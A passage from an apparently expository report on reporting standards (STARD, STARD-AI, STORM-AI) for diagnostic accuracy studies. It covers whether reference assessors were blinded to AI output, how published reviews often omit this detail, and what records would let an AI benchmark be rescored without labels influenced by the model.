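Reporting standards call for the information that such checklists require. STARD, the general standard for diagnostic accuracy studies, includes an item on whether the people who assessed the reference had the test results. This is narrower than Alkhattab and Bokhary's definition of independence, which also rules out access to the data that the AI system used. The EQUATOR Network's registry of reporting standards also lists *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). For orthopedics, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and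 Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* says that researchers should state whether the people interpreting the reference were blind to the AI's output and to clinical information that was not part of the reference. Researchers should also justify their choice of reference and acknowledge its limitations.

Reporting standards do not ensure that researchers say whether assessors were blind to the test results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies evaluating the performance* of combined HIV and syphilis tests found that studies described their reference methods well but often omitted this detail. Among 34 AI studies in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, only 14 reported blinding for the reference standard. The problem is more common in some reviews than in others. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus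 Erythematosus* rated 24 of 29 studies at low risk of bias from the reference and 3 at high risk, mainly because their assessors were not blind.

For an AI benchmark, a useful record would include the date each answer became final, any draft or highlight the labeler saw, the labeler's first and last answers, and the reason for any later correction. Other researchers could then recalculate the scores without the items that a particular model had influenced. If nobody collected this information, evaluators can at least describe the result accurately. When a study has no accepted reference standard, the FDA tells manufacturers to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, and to describe the comparison method. The hospital could likewise report that physicians left 88% of the model's codes unchanged, without calling that figure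 the model's accuracy.
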